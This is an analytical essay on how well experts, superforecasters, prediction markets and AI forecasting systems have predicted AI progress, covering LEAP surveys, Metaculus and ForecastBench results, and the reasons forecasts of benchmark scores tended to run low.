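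In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it will be after 2065. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, although people often quote it as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the corresponding date is about 2057. The panel's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

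The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions can come true.

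One question from that wave could resolve much sooner. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

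### The unsolved mathematics problem

AI may already have reached one of the AI Impacts milestones, decades ahead of the forecast. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

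LEAP's experts seem to have been closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That question was easier to resolve as yes, since substantial help would be enough. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

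A researcher whose median date was 2054 could still have given 2026 a probability of a few per cent. But such surprises have now happened repeatedly, on FrontierMath, at the Mathematical Olympiad and on MATH, each time earlier than most forecasters expected.

### How reliable is Todd's scorecard?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He includes his own forecasts and admits to several large errors.

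His main conclusion holds for benchmarks and revenue, and his figures mostly agree with other sources where they overlap. His 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's 40.7%. He is less exact on the time horizon. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April, but only the public's median was three hours, and METR published the result in May. His own FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was 97%. The score in September 2026 was 94%, not quite that high, but his forecast was clearly far too slow.

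The timing of the scorecard is a bigger problem. Todd published it in October 2026, when many of the questions about the end of that year were still open. A forecast of the best score or highest revenue can be proved too low as soon as something passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Leading companies passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in July. If Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion was too high, nobody could show that until the end of December. A scorecard published partway through will therefore tend to find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters made equal numbers of both.

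The ranking of the groups is less certain than the general conclusion. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in LEAP's early waves, but slightly more on METR's time horizon. It is hard to know how large the experts' lead is, or whether it has lasted, until the institute scores both groups on all the resolved questions.

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders depends on which of their statements he counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions that its unnamed editors consider settled, and marks four as wrong. Three of those four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most famous predictions,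 which are likely to be among the boldest, so its 20% success rate is no better a summary than Todd's verdict. But missing by a year is a larger error when the prediction is AI smarter than any human than when it is a test score.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid AI takeoff, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the shortfall is much larger in practical work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI systems can handle in real research are far shorter than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete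 in its own work with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

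## Public forecasting platforms and AI systems that forecast

Anyone can forecast on public platforms such as Metaculus, whereas LEAP and similar panels use forecasters who accepted an invitation. By 2023 Metaculus had resolved about 150 questions on AI. Some competitors on these platforms are now AI systems that research a question and give a probability. By late 2026 the best of them were about as accurate as leading human forecasters on short-range questions, although people disagree over how to measure this. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast AI itself.

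### Metaculus' record on AI questions

The median of Metaculus users' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.126 across all topics, but 0.237 in the site's artificial intelligence category. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* pointed out that the AI score was close to random, since answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

Metaculus (2023) replied in *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* that this category contained only a small share of its AI questions. The full set had 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 numeric and date questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The score across all the yes/no questions was 0.207.

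The average of 0.207 is still much worse than the site's usual 0.126. If the 64 results were independent, chance would typically move such an average by about 0.025 in either direction, so that gap is too large to be luck. The gap between 0.207 and the 0.25 scored by always answering 50% could just about be luck. Always answering 50% is also an easy rule to beat. About 30% of Metaculus questions resolve yes, and if these had done the same, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

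*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* suggests that users scored poorly because they were very uncertain, though they judged that uncertainty well. It found a score of 0.2027 on a set of AI questions, where perfectly calibrated people making the same forecasts would have expected 0.2032. Someone would get the users' score by saying 28% or 72% on every question and being right 72% of the time. The equivalent for a score of 0.126 is 15% or 85%.

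On the numeric and date questions, the average CRPS was 0.096, which Metaculus argues is harder to explain by luck than the yes/no result. Results were weaker in a separate tournament on AI progress, which used a log score where spreading the probability evenly over the question's range earns 0. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports an average of 0.701 when questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread.

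Forecasters in that tournament erred in both directions. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators, but they underestimated benchmark results. Errors in the AI Digest survey were similarly mixed.

According to an analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecasts in the tournament were no less accurate when the answer was further in the future. I don't expect this to hold over decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Metaculus warns that a good record on subjects such as access to hardware may not be enough to forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Its users' record on resolved questions is therefore only limited evidence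 that their many forecasts about "weakly general AI" are accurate.

### What prediction markets add

People trade on forecasts with real money on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so prices react quickly to news and can reflect unpublished information. This is useful for questions about a company's next model or a pending law.

Prices are quite accurate over short periods. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) examined 3,175 resolved questions on all subjects from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other platforms. The price, or the crowd's forecast where there was no market, had an average Brier score of 0.077. But many of the questions were already nearly settled, since half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

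Markets are less suitable for distant milestones because traders have to tie up their money. At 4% interest, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar then might therefore trade at 68 cents even if everyone were certain of the event, unless the site paid interest on open positions. Few people will tie up money for years to correct a small pricing error when they could earn more elsewhere.

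Markets also cover only the questions that attract traders. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they offer a small selection of general-interest questions and that people exploit the wording of the resolution criteria. Markets rarely offer conditional questions, such as how likely an accident would be if a government passed a certain law, because the site has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met.

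### How AI forecasters work

An AI forecaster usually consists of a general language model and a program that guides it through the research. The system built by Cassi AI, a forecasting company, works in stages:

1. It breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent material and filters out what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models make forecasts.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

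Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the company FutureSearch. The question was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a 7% probability, mainly because there are over 200 cold viruses and decades of work on vaccines have failed.

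Speed is the main advantage of these systems. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a system made by Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The systems still fail to read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and occasionally misapply the rules of probability. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster, doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

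Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and test it again. Human forecasters cannot practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. However, a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search result, so scores on past events are less reliable than scores on future events.

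The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A cheap AI forecast can be useful even if slightly less accurate, because a policymaker could ask hundreds of questions instead of one. Many forecasters already use AI for research. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the startup Mantic, treats the company's AI as another professional whose opinion can improve his own.

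### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

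On market questions, entrants in the main competition can see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the due date

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the price. The institute then converts the score into an index on which higher is better:

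index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the average Brier score of the market price over all the questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. A perfect set of forecasts gets 100 on the index, and an unadjusted Brier score of 0.25 corresponds to 50.

The human comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. The Brier score was 0.0830 for their median forecast and 0.1003 for the market price, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173.

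| Market questions, August 2026 | Adjusted score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown ten days earlier | about +0.008 | 70.9 |

Comparing index values from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because C rose as more questions resolved. Their forecasts and adjusted score did not change.

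### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this important because market questions often require judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions favour anyone who can process a lot of data.

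If it holds up, this milestone also came early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP survey published in February. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Some respondents added that, with so many systems entering, one would eventually pass the superforecasters by luck.

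The institute tested whether the results were compatible with equal accuracy and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others, so gaps this large would not be surprising if true accuracy were equal. But with only 57 human answers on market questions, the test could easily miss a real difference. Dominus puts the 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score at −0.0354 to −0.0016, which is about seven times as wide as the gap between them and Cassi.

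### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

The institute compares each forecaster with the market price on their own questions, so the age of the snapshot would matter less if the market were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026, but nobody knows whether it was. If traders now use AI, prices may have become harder to beat, which would favour the 2024 superforecasters in the comparison.

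In the Good Judgment Project, teams did considerably better than people working alone. ForecastBench takes the median of 39 forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a group, but not the discussion or the updating. It therefore compares AI with a one-off poll of superforecasters, not with the service that Good Judgment sells.

Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. And it suspects AI systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

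Its last piece of evidence is a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. That example is weak evidence, because moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. If the cut had not happened, a forecast of 100% would have received the worst possible score.

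The institute had already acknowledged some of this in its July announcement. It listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, said the results fitted parity between AI and humans better than an AI lead, and promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment fears that another round like the last would only produce newer human forecasts that would also go out of date. It wants a continuing competition with updates, several time horizons, and questions from decision-makers.

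### Has anyone beaten the market price?

The best evidence on copying comes from Dominus, who compared 527 entrants with the market price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse and none were significantly better.

The institute's own baseline models show how much of the accuracy can come from the market price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, little better than always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by repeating the price. Some more advanced systems also stay close to the market. One anonymous entrant among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove copying, since good forecasters will often agree. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

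The test compared the systems with the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the entrants' instructions. A system could therefore improve on the price it was given and still count as worse than the market. Dominus understates this difficulty by describing the result as a failure to beat the price the entrants were "handed". Even so, three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price.

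Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these results deserve more attention than two lucky results out of 527, because the institute and Good Judgment had already named both forecasters. This argument is not convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute named it for leading the same leaderboard, which means that much of the data used to select it was also used to test it. The superforecasters were in the study from the start, so their smaller lead is more persuasive, though it is based on 57 questions.

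Dominus also asked the institute why it compares entrants with the newer price. The institute answered that systems in the main competition have tools and can look up current information.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. It gives ten "Pros", selected for their excellent records on the site, some of the questions that AI systems, or "bots", answer in the same season. The ten bots that do best on the other questions form the opposing team, so Metaculus doesn't choose them by their results against the Pros. The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots.

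For a yes/no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for that season's 99 questions. This interval is better evidence of near-equality than a large p-value, because it makes a Pro lead of more than about five points unlikely. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus' earlier results as proof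 that Pros led "by a large margin", but that argument is now out of date.

The newest results, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show an even smaller gap between bots and Pros, though the change since spring is well within chance. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots helps, but as with human crowds, adding weak forecasters can make the aggregate worse. In summer, a team of the top ten bots was almost level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

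### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to anyone, and hundreds of people and bots forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth. In the spring Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI came third.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that good AI forecasters are now cheap to build or that luck played a large part in the final ranking, and probably both.

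The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against Pros. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, which helps a program that can update continually. De Neufville compares such standings to "exhibition results".

Companies also point to their trading profits. FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi between June and September, which is too short a record to show much. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the money about 55,000 times. Someone making fair bets with no skill has at most a one in 55,000 chance of making that much. The result is less impressive than it would be for a trader chosen in advance, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among enough traders a few will be extraordinarily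 lucky.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, while Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch sell AI forecasts. Metaculus offers the services of its Pros and runs tournaments for bots. The Forecasting Research Institute gets attention when its benchmark produces a striking result, but it also has ties to the human side through its adviser Barbara Mellers, who co-led the Good Judgment Project. I therefore put more weight on the matches between Pros and bots, whose rules Metaculus fixed in advance, than on any company's account of its own success.

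### Distant, conditional and AI questions

Most of this evidence covers no more than a few months. Riviere thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. For example, nobody can fully score FutureSearch's 7% forecast for respiratory infections before 2040.

Conditional questions are important for policy. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

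Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If forecasters expect more AI accidents when a government passes a safety law, that is probably because governments pass such laws when they already have reason to expect trouble, though the law might also cause accidents. An AI could separate these explanations by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what happens.

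Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution to one. One such surprise proves little, and some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

Metaculus could test this by scoring the AI questions in its bot tournaments separately. It would also be worth changing the standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots, which includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice could make a bot too cautious about AI benchmarks, just as the habits superforecasters learned on geopolitical questions could make them too cautious.

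## Why forecasts of AI progress ran low, and whether trend lines do better

Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they have. Researchers can test the usual explanations against the forecasters' written reasons and their errors on other kinds of questions. Extending past trends would have been more accurate in several cases, but has also produced some very large errors.

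### Expecting little change

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the status quo usually held. A forecaster quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025) says the most important superforecasting technique is to look up historical base rates and "weigh these heavily in the analysis". He adds that forecasters have long done well by not assuming a radically different future.

In Metaculus' AI progress tournament, forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and publications. If this habit were the main cause, their forecasts should have been too low for everything that was growing. Open Philanthropy found no overall bias when it pooled the 69 resolved questions. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high, with the result falling below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. However, some of these questions had little to do with AI progress.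 The ones on computing power mostly concerned supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

LEAP's forecasters also expected progress. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that when the panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro, the best systems had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, or about 7%. The median expert's forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 was double that, but still too low, since GPT-5.2 solved five problems, or about 33%.

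Some forecasters also thought progress might stop. According to Murphy and colleagues, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI would stay close to its 2025 level until 2030. Taking that possibility seriously lowers a median forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 28% to a plateau and 72% to continued progress, and any result under a plateau would be lower than any result without one. The median is the point with half the probability below it, so

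0.28 + 0.72F = 0.5, which gives F = 0.31

where F is the share of the continued-progress results that fall below the median. The forecaster's median is thus only the 31st percentile of what they expect if progress continues. If it does continue, about 69% of results will be above their median, even if they judged everything correctly. Some of the low forecasts may therefore have been reasonable allowances for a plateau that didn't happen.

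### Old figures and news from the laboratories

A forecast that treats an out-of-date figure as current will be too low even if its growth rate is right. If a quantity doubles every T months and the figure is n months old, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2^(n/T), no matter how far ahead the forecast date is. For example, if the quantity doubles every four months and the figure is four months old, the forecast will be half what it should be.

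Out-of-date figures explain part of why forecasts ran low, but not most of it. In the AI Digest survey, the old figure for AI company revenue probably accounts for less than half of the error in the revenue forecast. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from an out-of-date record of 55%, yet the median forecast was too high.

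Attention to the AI laboratories clearly changed at least one forecast. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%. Mayland explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that base rates gave him little reason for optimism, because the seven problems had been around for roughly a century on average and mathematicians had solved only one. He was influenced most by a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland thought other panelists might not have seen it. OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 20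 months after Hassabis' statement.

(Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, because LEAP's question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't meet that deadline. Todd's 7% for the same date would score 0.86 on a question about whether AI had found a correct solution, but about 0.005 under LEAP's rules.)

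Still, there is little evidence that working in the industry is enough to correct the error. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. This is a weak test of inside knowledge, since only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading companies. Company leaders, who have the most inside knowledge, have often been too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, the best estimate was six to 18 months.

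### Reading an S-curve as a straight line

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while the tasks are too hard for almost every system, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd admits he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters can allow for the curve by converting a score p into log-odds:

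log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower scores are negative and higher scores are positive. The logistic curve, the most common type of S-curve, becomes a straight line on this scale. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, which is close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20% and much larger than the 0.20 added by a rise from 10% to 12%, so Todd's comparison is about right.

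FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. A forecaster in May who drew a straight line through the two scores would have seen a rise of 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 a month. Four more months add about 17 points, which gives 65% for September. Using log-odds takes a few more steps:

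1. The log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 for July and ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 for May.
2. They rose by 2.86 in ten months, or 0.286 a month.
3. Four more months add 1.15, which brings them to 1.07.
4. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^−1.07), or about 74%.

The score reported in September was 97.6%. The log-odds forecast was closer than the straight line, but still 23 percentage points too low. A score of 97.6% has log-odds of 3.71, so the log-odds rose more than three times as fast between May and September as in the ten months before.

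A change in the test may explain much of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. The September score is for the corrected set, and the two earlier scores are for the original. A system got no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer was wrong, so any such problems kept the highest possible score below 100%. If a fifth of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, the earlier scores would be 6.25% and 60% of the problems a system could get credit for solving, and the log-odds line would give 84% for September. If two fifths had wrong answers, the line would give 95%.

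Both shares are invented, and many of the errors may have been minor. But forecasters in May had little reason to expect a large correction. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the benchmark's developers had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty.

Two scores would be weak evidence even if the test had stayed the same. A line fits any two points perfectly on either scale, so the fit can't show which scale is better or how much scores usually vary around the line. A third score from December 2025 would have helped distinguish the scales, because the straight line passes through about 26% in that month and the log-odds line through 18%. On 50 problems, chance can also easily put a system's score seven points above or below its true level, and changing the May score by that much changes the log-odds forecast to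 66% or 81%.

A trend line through only two scores can also give a forecast that is much too high. On the main FrontierMath set, OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. A log-odds line through those scores gives 84% one month later, but the best score a year later was 40.7%. An Epoch AI researcher who had simulated benchmark progress wrote in May 2025 that he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. He later thought he had reacted too strongly to o3.

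It is hard to know how many forecasters made Todd's mistake. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that AI Digest's respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low. One of the main errors was not extending a trend at all. These respondents just wrote that the benchmark seemed hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents did allow for the S-curve, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part. The median forecast was seven points too high. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above the maximum possible score of about 1.82, probably because the forecasters hadn't checked for one.

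### The faster trend since 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time developers began training models to use more computing power on each answer. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace or return to the earlier one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster pace.

Two measures show how large the difference was. METR's time horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but has recently doubled about every four. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The table extends each measure from an earlier record, first at the older rate and then at the faster one. The starting points are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February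 2025 and GPT-5's index score of 150 in August 2025.

| | At the older rate | At the faster rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index, September 2026 | 159 | 166 | 167 |

The faster rate was much closer on both measures, and almost exactly right on the index. The index test slightly favors the faster rate, because Epoch estimated the 15 points a year from data that ran to December 2025, some months after the starting point. On the time horizon, even the faster rate was too slow, although METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain.

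LEAP's panel seems to have expected growth in the 80% time horizon to return to its older rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median expert's forecast. Doubling every 4.2 months would bring it to 6 hours, Todd's forecast. The match fits Todd's explanation better than it fits a general belief that nothing changes, though it doesn't prove that the experts used the older rate.

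The 6-hour figure also depends heavily on its starting point. Three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. Starting from that one result, the same doubling time gives about 11 hours instead of 6. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it may become impossible to check whether the 50% trend has continued.

Forecasters can't predict a change of pace by extending a trend. Someone who extended the pre-2024 trend in 2023 would have predicted too little progress, and someone who extends the current trend will predict too much if progress slows.

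### When one assumption ruins a model

More elaborate extrapolations can fail because of a single number. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model that estimated how much computation training artificial general intelligence would take and when developers could afford it. Its central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox later compared the model's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's updated version, with data from Epoch AI.

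The models' estimates of spending and the price of computing were roughly right. Their main error was on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less computation. The models used a rate of about 30% a year, but the data showed about 200%. Correcting this and smaller errors in the same direction raises the yearly growth in effective computation, which counts both hardware and better methods, from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold. If that rate held, a trillionfold increase would take 12 years instead of 22. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

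Cotra had based the low figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used fixed values for such uncertain quantities. Giving each a range would have produced a wider spread of dates and shown which assumption mattered most. (Cotra went on to finish third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey.)

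The 2030 date has not been tested, so nobody knows whether the corrected model is accurate. Crox also made the correction after seeing five more years of data.

A much simpler extrapolation did better than LEAP's forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Extending the trend put parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, a few months before the central date, whereas LEAP's median forecasts for AI to pass the human baseline were 2028 or later. Passing superforecasters is harder than matching them, and Good Judgment disputes the parity claim, so this comparison somewhat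 overstates the trend line's advantage. The extrapolation also covered only a little over a year, while the Bio Anchors forecast covered decades.

### One surprise counted many times

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. Sceptics can reply that benchmarks are misleading. Researchers build them from tasks that current systems can't do, and companies then work to raise their scores. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to improve their company's score on SWE-bench Verified.

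This is a good reason not to use benchmark scores to measure AI's general usefulness. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick feedback and are much tidier than real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code. But forecasters knew they were predicting benchmark scores, so they could have allowed for companies' efforts to raise them. The AI Digest results don't fit the argument well either. Forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which companies tried hard to improve, and much too low on Cybench, where many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores.

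Another objection is that several low forecasts may be one mistake counted several times, because better general-purpose models raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The variance of an average shows how much this matters. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent forecasts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions, which was only about eight for the persuasion tournament's 38 if their average correlation was 0.1:

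m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, m equals n, and if r is 1, any number of questions counts as one. Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.4. The 0.7 is only an example, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI benchmarks.

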